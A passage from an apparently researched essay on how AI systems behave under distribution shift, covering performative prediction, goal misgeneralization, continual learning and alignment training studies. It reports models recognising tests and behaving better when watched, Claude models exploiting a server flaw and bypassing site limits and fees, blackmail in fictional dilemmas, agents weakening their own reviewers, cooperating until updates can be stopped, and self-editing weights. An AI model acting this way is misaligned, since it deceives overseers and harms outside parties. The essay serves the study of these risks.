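If ε is 0.5, the predictions are 10%, 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, and eventually settle at 20%. At that point the bank predicts 20% and 20% of its customers default, so retraining changes nothing. If ε is 1.2, the predictions are 10%, 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%. Each prediction raises the next year's default rate, until almost everybody defaults.

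Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the world's sensitivity, the most the data can move per unit of change in the model. The loss is the error that training minimises. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper bound on how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. If the bank minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1.

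Retraining can also fail by overshooting. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one-half, and 1 if it predicts less. A traffic app might work like this if drivers avoid a bridge when the app forecasts a jam there and crowd onto it otherwise. After each retraining, the app forecasts the opposite of what is about to happen, so its forecasts alternate forever.

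Even if retraining settles, it may settle somewhere bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the worst available point for any sensitivity between half the limit and the limit. For example, suppose a shop chooses an amount of promotion θ, demand z is then 0.8θ, and profit is zθ − θ²/2. If the shop treats last month's demand as fixed, it does best by setting θ equal to z. Starting from 1, it cuts promotion to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on toward zero, where it earns no profit. If it had kept θ at 1, it would have earned 0.3 every month.

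Perdomo and colleagues show that a settled model is close to the best one when sensitivity is low, provided the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a much wider class of learning methods, showing that any method will settle if its average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero. This makes settling more likely in practice but doesn't improve the model that a method settles on.

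These results support the remedy. If the world's response to a system is weak enough, trainers don't have to foresee it, because repeated retraining can adapt the system to that response. However, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. That rules out lasting changes, such as an agent cutting down all the trees in a wood. The results also concern where retraining ends up, and a great deal of harm could happen before then.

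### Finding the levels where goal and proxy differ

Trainers can sometimes produce a situation that would expose a proxy but include it too rarely to change the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent earns one point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per level on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.001 of the best possible average, the agent may never learn to look for the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves more generally that a proxy can survive if the share of levels that would expose it is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

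The paper's alternative is to judge an agent by the levels where it does worst. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible. A corner-seeking agent has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. If training brings the agent's worst regret to within a small margin of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of levels is provably within the same margin of the best possible.

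The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that separated the goal from the proxy, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Training on randomly sampled levels worked only when these levels were fairly common:

| Maze | Goal | Proxy | Share of separating levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
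| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that helped greatly in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these mazes. The strongest adversary edited difficult levels to create more like them and had access to the exact best score for every level. Agents trained with it pursued the right goal at every share tested above zero, even when only one sampled level in 100,000 separated goal from proxy.

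In a realistic task, nobody knows the best possible score, so a more practical adversary estimated regret from the highest score the agent had ever achieved on each level. In the keys-and-chests maze, this worked worse than random sampling. Agents seldom got high scores by luck on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated regret on the levels that would have exposed the proxy.

If random sampling never produced a separating level, the method worked only when the adversary's edits could create one. The guarantee therefore covers only levels that the designers made it possible to generate. In Monster Gridworld, an adversary that could lengthen episodes would probably have done so, since the shield-collecting agents did badly once the monsters were gone. But the designers would first have had to make episode length adjustable. The method also needs a reward that is correct in rare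 and strange levels, where designers are most likely to have got it wrong.

The paper suggests that more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries. This is a promising response to the third premise because the same abilities that lead a system into new situations could help its trainers find those situations first. It should work best for tasks that a computer can simulate accurately, such as some kinds of programming. It is less promising when the outcome depends on how people, companies or governments react.

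### Opportunities that trainers can't safely offer

Some situations are hard to include in training because a realistic version would be dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who led the work that introduced mesa-objectives, has said it is very difficult to overcome the shift from situations where a model can't profitably turn against its developers to situations where it can. To train a model on a real chance to disable its monitoring or copy its weights to an outside server, the developers would have to give it that chance, and if the model took it, they might not be able to train it again.

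Developers can offer a fake opportunity instead, but it can stand in for a real one only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model misuses its access in 10% of the cases it treats as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its developers will measure a misuse rate of 1%. If it recognises all of them, they will measure zero, and running more of the same tests won't reveal the misuse. Training on the tests won't help much either, because the model already behaves in them as a model that never misused its access would.

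Models can already recognise some tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in 2025 that Anthropic's model said it suspected a test about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test simply made the model's ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning. Even with this fairly innocent mechanism, the test results would be misleading if those principles were less prominent in real use.

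Later models have shown more signs of recognising tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found such signs in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was using a lot of reasoning. Apollo used different tests from Anthropic's, so the two percentages don't measure a trend. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that comes with a release, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test recognition than GPT-6 Astra. Counts like these can miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

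Developers could respond by building tests from ordinary work, such as tasks that people gave to earlier models. Real tasks probably contain fewer clues that they are tests than invented ones do, and a large sample can reveal fairly rare faults. A fault that occurs independently in one task in 10,000 has about a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 tasks.

The first premise causes a problem for such tests, though. People choose tasks according to what they think a model can do. A sample of the work they gave to earlier models will therefore underrepresent the longer jobs and wider access they will give to a better one. Developers can guess what those jobs will be, but then they are inventing tests again.

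OpenAI acknowledges that test recognition limits its alignment evaluations. It also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools in external deployment. This monitoring covers situations that come up in actual use, but only after they occur.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did in some tests that weren't isolated from the real world. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms they shouldn't have, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found did very little harm.

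Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several kinds of failure. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, discovered a flaw there and exploited it to finish its calculation. A less capable model would probably have stopped at the error message and never faced the decision whether to break into a server. This fits the third premise well, since the model's own skill led it to that decision.

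Other cases had less to do with skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page first. In a separate test, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy by accident.

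A gap in training coverage partly explains why the models bypassed safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, Anthropic is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. But it is also fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for getting round restrictions on their tools. To that extent, the models were doing what they had been trained to do, and training them on more situations with the same faulty reward would have made the problem worse.

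Anthropic also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, and it moved some evaluations offline. This was a sensible way to prevent further harm, but it removed the real web from the tests. Developers face this trade-off whenever a model's actions have consequences outside the test, because the features that make a test safe also make it less like deployment.

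Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. If developers train a model to attack systems freely in simulations, its good behaviour elsewhere depends on its ability to tell simulations from real systems. But tests of whether it would misuse real opportunities are informative only if it can't tell that the opportunities are simulated.

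### Whether small steps keep the gaps small

Developers could reply that they don't need to cover every situation in advance. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, it will reach few situations that its predecessor didn't, and developers can add those to training before the next step. Perdomo and colleagues' condition on sensitivity gives this reply some support, because when sensitivity is low, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

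How small the gap stays depends on how long the system works for. Suppose a new policy differs from the old one in one step in every 1,000, chosen at random. By an argument that Ross and colleagues use in analysing DAgger, the chance that the two have parted by the end of T steps is

$$1-(1-0.001)^T$$

For a task of 100 steps, this is about 10%, so the situations the old policy encountered still cover nearly everything. For a task of 10,000 steps, it is over 99.9%. The two policies may still encounter similar situations, but the size of the change doesn't guarantee it. As developers give agents longer tasks, they would have to make each increase in capability smaller to keep the same assurance.

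Small steps also work better against some kinds of feedback than others. If the traffic app adjusts its forecast only slightly after each day, the forecast stays close to one-half instead of swinging between extremes. But if the bank with a sensitivity of 1.2 moves its prediction only a tenth of the way towards last year's default rate, the prediction still rises every year, though more slowly, until nearly everyone defaults.

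In other cases, a small change crosses a threshold. In the earlier model of a wood, an agent that chops 0.99 trees per step leaves between five and six trees standing indefinitely, while one that chops 1.01 clears the wood in about 150 steps. The two runs look much alike for most of that time.

Access can also jump while capability stays the same. A coding model gains thousands of new options when someone connects it to the live web. Developers can make access gradual too, for instance by letting an agent spend £10 without approval, then £100, then £1,000. Each stage gives the agent a real opportunity to do harm, but the harm is small enough to repair, so these stages cover some of what a simulation can't. This is the best argument for small steps. The approach works only if developers examine what happens at each limit before they raise it, and whether they have time depends on how fast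 they release new systems. It also assumes that an agent which is careful with £1,000 will be careful with £1 million, which may not hold if the agent has learned to treat small sums as tests.

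## Whether good values can hold in states never trained on

Gaps in training do harm only if a system's values fail to carry over to the situations training left out. A nurse who cares about her patients doesn't need training in every illness to know she should try to help. If an AI system's values carried over as well as hers, its developers could safely leave many situations out of training.

Researchers disagree about whether alignment or capabilities generalise further. Alignment here means that a system pursues what people want it to, and capabilities are its abilities to understand the world and act in it. Each generalises to the extent that it keeps working outside the situations in training.

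### Why abilities might carry over better than values

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that capabilities do hold in states a system was never trained on, because a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions and "reality hits back". But many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and no failed prediction shows which of them is wrong. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that any workable plan for alignment would probably have to deal with this problem. He thought people could solve it, but that the field wasn't trying to.

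*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of a model that learns from flawed training data to guess that the answer to any logarithm problem starts with a 2. Later, the model uses a logarithm to work out how a suspension bridge will behave in a storm, and the results make no sense. It can trace the mistake and ignore the habit from then on without a trainer's help, because the habit gets in the way of what it is trying to do.

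Suppose the flawed data leads a model to value both being nice and making people dependent on it. The second desire won't make any calculation fail, so if the model notices this desire, it can only judge it by its other desires. It may keep the desire, drop it, or give up niceness instead. The model would correct itself if it wanted the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that wish and make it strong enough to override the others.

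People also treat their abilities differently from their desires. Adrenaline helps people escape from a tiger but can spoil a maths exam, so they learn to calm themselves beforehand. Sexual desire leads to fewer children than it once did, but few people try to correct that.

The essay adds that training can teach abilities even when developers make mistakes. If they mean to train a model on weather data and accidentally give it Spanish Wikipedia, it will still learn a lot. Mistakes matter more in alignment training. If the people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable. The essay also suggests that a well-meaning model might score worse in training than a less scrupulous one, because it would sometimes stop to consider whether a task was worth doing. How often that happens would depend on the tasks and how developers score them.

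In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes explains why abilities might keep growing long after training. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build on the results. The chess program AlphaZero also improved without new data, but it had a built-in simulator that determined who had won. Mathematicians made progress for centuries without such a checker by judging whether ideas made sense, and people use the same judgement in law, business and military strategy.

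This three-part process works in any field where some plans succeed and others fail. It also gives a system options that didn't exist when it was trained, so the system itself produces the distribution shift. Byrnes argues that the system's abilities remain effective after the shift because it can still observe which plans succeed, but that it gets no comparable feedback on which outcomes are good.

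In 2025 Byrnes thought the publicly available models could not yet do all this by themselves, mainly because they had no good way to accumulate what they worked out. A person who discovers a mistake can stop believing it for good, and the next textbook can leave it out, whereas a model lost most of its conclusions when the conversation ended. Agents that keep notes, like those Liang and colleagues studied, can now accumulate conclusions in a simple way, though their weights stay the same.

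The full "sharp left turn" argument makes three claims, and the evidence for each is different:

1. An AI system's abilities will carry over to many fields it was not trained in.
2. Methods that kept earlier systems aligned will stop working when this happens.
3. People will be unable to step in, because they notice too late or can't find better methods in time.

Some versions add that the new abilities will arrive suddenly. That would make the third claim more likely, but a slow transition would also end badly if the old methods failed and nobody found new ones.

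Commercial pressure could produce more models with the dangerous combination of abilities that carry over to new situations and values that don't. When a model's abilities don't carry over, it does its job badly, so developers notice and keep working until they have one whose abilities do. They may not notice when a model's values don't carry over, particularly if it still does its job well.

### Why values might carry over better than abilities

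Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues instead that values will probably generalize further, mainly because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof, for example, is usually much easier than finding one. In RLHF, the part that scores answers is often only a small addition to a large language model, and it still works fairly well. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Uncertainty is also easier to handle in values than in capabilities. A system can assume that outcomes it is unsure about are bad and avoid them, but caution won't help it build a bridge if it doesn't know how.

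People can also have opinions about things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes, summarising this side of the debate, gives the example that someone can oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. If a model learns such opinions from people, they could still guide it well after it becomes more capable than people.

The argument from human development supports less than it seems to. Children are good at judging outcomes by their own desires, and easily recognise ice cream as something they want. But the comparison with evolution uses fitness as the standard, and by that standard their judgement about ice cream is worse than a forager's was about fruit. The example shows that people can still judge outcomes by their desires in new situations, but not that those desires still serve whatever shaped them.

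Checking can also fail when good plans are rare, even if it is much easier than planning. Suppose a judge approves every good plan and wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. If a share g of all the plans a system considers are good, the share of approved plans that are good is

$$\frac{g}{g + 0.001\,(1-g)}$$

When one plan in 100 is good, about 91% of the plans the judge approves are good. On a harder task, where one plan in a million is good, only about 0.1% of the approved plans are good, even though the judge is equally accurate. Millidge accepts that a system could find bad plans that the judge approves if developers let it optimise directly against a weaker judge without restraint, and that the judge is typically weaker in current systems.

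Human history also includes examples that better support the optimists. People still avoid pain and injury as they did before civilisation, even though the dangers are now cars instead of predators. An AI with an equally strong aversion to killing people might do many surprising things and still not kill anyone. The human aversion to pain and injury may have lasted because injuries do the same kind of harm whatever causes them, whereas sweetness was only a sign of calories. Even so, people can now stop pain without healing the injury, using opioids such as fentanyl.

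Language models also start with far more information about human values than selection could give people. A commenter on Byrnes's essay mentions millions of personal stories, court decisions and thousands of philosophy books. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that models now understand human values "fairly innately". In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand them.

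However, a system could understand a value without pursuing it, just as most people who understand inclusive fitness don't try to maximise it. Millidge's case is strongest for the claim that a capable system would know what people want. Millidge is more cautious about whether it would want the same things, and admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error.

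### How much depends on supervision

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. Optimists tend to imagine people working alongside an AI, as most users do now. When the work opens up a new option, they can say what they think of it. Pessimists imagine an AI working by itself for a long time, in which each discovery it makes changes its options and perhaps the concepts it thinks with.

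How often people check on an AI could matter a lot, even if the robustness of its values stays the same. Suppose its values have a 99% chance of surviving each round of discoveries, and people can repair any damage when they check. The values have about a 95% chance of lasting from one check to the next if people check every five rounds, but less than a 1% chance if they check every 500.

Byrnes doubts that people will keep supervising AI systems closely, because they will want systems that can work things out without them. An AI couldn't run a company if a person had to explain every new idea to it. Developers might instead give a system an explicit goal they like, which natural selection never did with fitness. Byrnes thinks this could work but leans towards pessimism, since the goal would have to survive an unlimited number of discoveries and there is no precedent for that. Byrnes is also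 unsure whether an AI could apply its creativity to a technical problem without also rethinking how to satisfy its own drives.

People can also correct a system's values between one model and the next. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". Such corrections make the second claim less worrying if each new model differs only a little from the last, but they don't help with changes that happen while a single model is working by itself.

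As the title of *To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* suggests, we need to know how reliably a system's values generalise, not just whether they generalise further than its abilities. If its abilities hold up in 90% of new situations and its values in 99.9%, and the two kinds of failure are independent, it will competently pursue bad values in about nine of every 10,000 new situations. How serious that is depends on what the system can do in those situations. The essay suggests that a system built for a limited purpose would need less robust values than one that was going to improve itself beyond anyone's control, though the limited system would at least have to not want to start improving itself that way.

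### What training experiments have found

The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's models. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's emails learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

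When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of their safety training was ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore hadn't learned how to behave as agents, so they relied on what they had learned from human-written text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

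The team then trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in the three kinds of dilemma:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
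| Advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The first result is surprising because the model had seen about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do. To produce better examples, the researchers told a model to think carefully about its values, then removed that instruction before training on its answers. The new answers explained why misbehaving would be wrong, which made a large difference.

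In the advice examples, a person faces a dilemma and the AI only has to discuss it. These examples looked much less like the tests, but they worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times larger. The quality of the advice examples also mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

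The two kinds of training differed more on a broader automated audit, where the advice examples produced the best overall score. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on audits outside the training distribution. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in other ways too.

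The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, the combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on the right behaviour alone fixed little beyond the tests, as the pessimists would expect, but teaching the reasons for it carried over to quite different situations, which supports the other side. This may be because a bare refusal fits many possible lessons, such as "don't fall for this kind of trap" and "don't coerce people", and giving the reasons helps rule out the first. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to fully understand why their methods work, and they don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

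OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much less carry-over. It compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, another on the same number about AIs choosing to behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

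On multiple-choice questions like the situations in the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In agentic tests, the three did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for people's well-being, training on documents about badly behaved AIs produced better behaviour. The researchers suggest that documents about either kind of AI may have made the model pay more attention to alignment.

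This shows that reading about good behaviour doesn't reliably make a model behave well, but it doesn't directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues. Their documents described the character and principles they wanted Claude to have, while OpenAI's described fictional choices. Anthropic's full method combined documents with other safety training.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from an overview of research plans rather than a single experiment, but Anthropic's interpretability team does investigate such failures. The earlier study's successes may therefore be harder to repeat across all of a model's behaviour.

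Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The results on larger models are some evidence against the claim that alignment methods stop working as capabilities grow. They show that developers can reuse a method on a larger model, but not that one model's values persist as it learns more. The agents also had benchmarks that measured each fault, which developers won't have for faults nobody has thought of.

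Tests give developers at least some evidence of how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in use. Models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected.

### Whether the models produced the shifts

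None of these training experiments isolated a shift that the model itself had produced. Kutasov and colleagues wrote the dilemmas, OpenAI chose the tests, and Chen and colleagues supplied the larger models. In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers affect what it faces next, and many situations in real use result from a model's own actions. But neither comparison separates those situations from the rest.

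Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that when AI agents start other agents to review their work, they sometimes give them instructions that make the reviews much less critical. It tentatively attributes this to a general habit, learned in training, of playing down problems. An agent that can appoint its own reviewer has some control over how closely its work is examined, so a fault in its values can weaken the check meant to catch it. The observation comes from ordinary use, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often agents give such instructions or confirm the cause.

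Byrnes argues that today's models can't settle the dispute because they haven't yet gone through the change that worries the pessimists. A commenter replied that if progress is continuous, there should be some warning first. Researchers could look for this warning by letting an agent work for weeks and retain what it learns, while recording the situations its work leads to. They could then put a fresh copy of the same model in those situations. If the agent behaved worse than the copy, something it had acquired would be weakening its values. If both behaved badly, the agent's work would have led it into situations its original values didn't cover.

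## What continued training after deployment can and cannot correct

If developers never stopped training a system, its values wouldn't need to hold in every new situation, because developers could score its behavior whenever a proxy failed and correct it with the next update. The agents in Monster Gridworld would probably have stopped collecting shields if they had kept learning after the monsters were gone. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that deployed agents have to adapt to distribution shift, ideally from their own experience and without losing older abilities.

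Researchers call this continual learning. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts an agent as a continual learner if its weights, its memory, its tools or the software that runs it keep changing in lasting ways while people use it. By this definition, a coding agent that keeps notes on a project is already a weak continual learner. Updating a large model's weights during use is less common, but researchers are working on it. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google Research presented in October 2026, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it has recently learned into its long-term weights.

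### Each action is still a first test

Evan Hubinger has argued that learning during use is no better than ordinary training at making a model pursue the right goal. When the model acts at step t, it has trained only on steps 1 to t − 1, so it is in the same position as a model released after t − 1 steps of training. Feedback on step t can only change what the model does from step t + 1 onwards. Hubinger adds that learning during use is more dangerous because the model makes its mistakes in the real world, whereas developers usually train models in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world.

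Shah and colleagues make the same point, and add that an action could break the training process. For example, a model might start a copy of itself on another server, where no update would reach it. Their Tree Gridworld agent kept learning but still cut down every tree. Natural selection has also continued, yet many people have drives that lead them to have fewer descendants than they could.

Hubinger's argument holds however often developers update a model, but it doesn't account for how much step t differs from earlier steps. A model updated yesterday has usually trained on situations more like today's than a model frozen a year ago. Continued training also works well for stopping a model from repeating a mistake. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake once in every 10,000 actions, and after the first mistake it takes another 10,000 actions before its developers notice and fix the fault.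 Over a million actions, a frozen model would make the mistake about 100 times, while the updated model would make it about twice, the first time and, on average, once more before the fix. This is a large improvement if people can repair the damage.

### Irrecoverable actions

An action is irrecoverable if later updates can't undo its harm or its effect on the training process. A medical system might recommend a fatal dose, or an office assistant might destroy the only copy of a company's records. Preventing the second mistake doesn't help much if the first one was fatal. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an irrecoverable action each time it acts, the chance that it takes at least one in 10,000 actions is

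$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Updates after deployment can lower the risk of an unrecoverable error only by training the model on recoverable ones, such as near misses. A model that deletes a file with a backup may learn not to delete files without one. But it has to learn this before it makes the unrecoverable error, and the lesson has to carry over to the more serious case.

To keep the overall risk of a failure at 1% over a million actions, developers would need a per-action failure rate of about one in 100 million. Testing can't realistically confirm such a rate, because even 95% confidence would require about 300 million independent trials without a failure.

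Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most learning methods with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and work essentially by trying everything. The guarantees concern the average error rate, so a learner that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 actions and 1,000 in its first million counts as a success, because its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. But the total number of mistakes has risen tenfold, and the total matters more if any of them could be fatal.

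Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They measure how much worse the learner is than the mentor at avoiding catastrophe:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,m_t) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here μ is the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, x is the situation, m is what the mentor would do and y is what the learner does. Multiplying the chances gives the probability of getting through all T steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must keep asking for help at a steady rate or, in the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if standard methods could learn the mentor's policy in a world without catastrophes, the learner's disadvantage and its rate of asking both fall towards zero as T grows. This result assumes that if the mentor's action was safe in one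 situation, it is probably safe in a similar one.

The basic rule in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is that the agent carries on as usual if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. This is a good answer to the 63% problem because the agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. But it requires someone who knows the right answer and is available to give it. An agent whose growing abilities keep leading it into unfamiliar situations will have to keep asking.

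The measure R also leaves out some of the harm an agent can do by changing its situation, because both products use the situations the learner actually got into. If the learner gets itself into a position where even the mentor would have only an even chance of avoiding disaster, it loses nothing under R as long as it then does what the mentor would have done.

### When online training is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano describes a condition under which continued training would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about how the system behaves on average over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. When the situations it faces change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining will eventually adapt it, and the damage in the meantime will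 be small. Developers don't have to anticipate difficult decisions, because they can train on the ones that come up.

Formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming the system is aligned from then on. Let k be the delay before training on one decision can affect later ones, counted in decisions. Christiano's aim is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to be at most about

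$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

times a constant. Suppose no decision can cost more than £1 and each update takes 100 decisions to arrive. Ignoring the constant, the loss over a million decisions is at most £100,000, or 10p per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most £1 million, or 1p per decision. If a single decision could cost £1 million, the limit for a million decisions would be £100 billion, which is no reassurance at all.

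The bound has been proved only for convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them if an aligned model isn't much harder for training to find than a misaligned one. He treats the low-stakes setting as a simpler problem to solve first, and doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

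Small decisions can add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even then, the world could gradually get worse if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

A system can also make its own later decisions more consequential. In the simple model of a wood, chopping down one of ten trees does little harm because it soon grows back, but once earlier chopping has left only one tree, chopping it down ends all future harvests. Similarly, an assistant program that does well with small purchases may end up managing a company's accounts. Developers would therefore have to keep checking after release that the condition still holds.

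### Whether constant updating deters misbehaviour

The low-stakes condition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training. A system that could do so might still behave well because it expected its developers to respond. If its goals differed from theirs, and it predicted that misbehaviour would lead to an update that removed those goals, it would have a reason to behave.

Hubinger accepts that continued training might make it harder for such a model to turn against its developers. But the model's safest plan might be to cooperate until it could stop the updates, and only then pursue its own aims. Hubinger doesn't think this delay is necessarily good, because developers would lose the warning they get when a model misbehaves early and people can repair the damage. The period of good behavior would also make the model's record look better than it should.

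The threat of removal may also be weak. *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior* points out that developers soon retire nearly all their models anyway. The median public model from OpenAI or Anthropic has lasted about a year and a half, recent ones less, and most internal research versions less still. A model that expects to be replaced within months has little to lose by being removed earlier. The threat of retraining is similarly weak if routine updates will change the model's aims however it behaves.

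Deterrence also works only on a model that understands it is in training and plans accordingly. The shield-collecting agents weren't hiding anything, so a threat wouldn't have changed their behavior.

A model's ability to alter its own training depends partly on skill, which models are starting to acquire. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some marked maths problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits to itself and withdrew five. The best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. A developer could refuse to give a model this access. The researchers recommend that a person approve every model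 that has modified itself.

### When a system influences its own feedback

Christiano's argument assumes that developers can score decisions well, which he calls finding a good objective. One commenter on his essay thinks existing techniques have largely solved this problem for low-stakes decisions, but experience with training on users' reactions gives reasons to doubt that.

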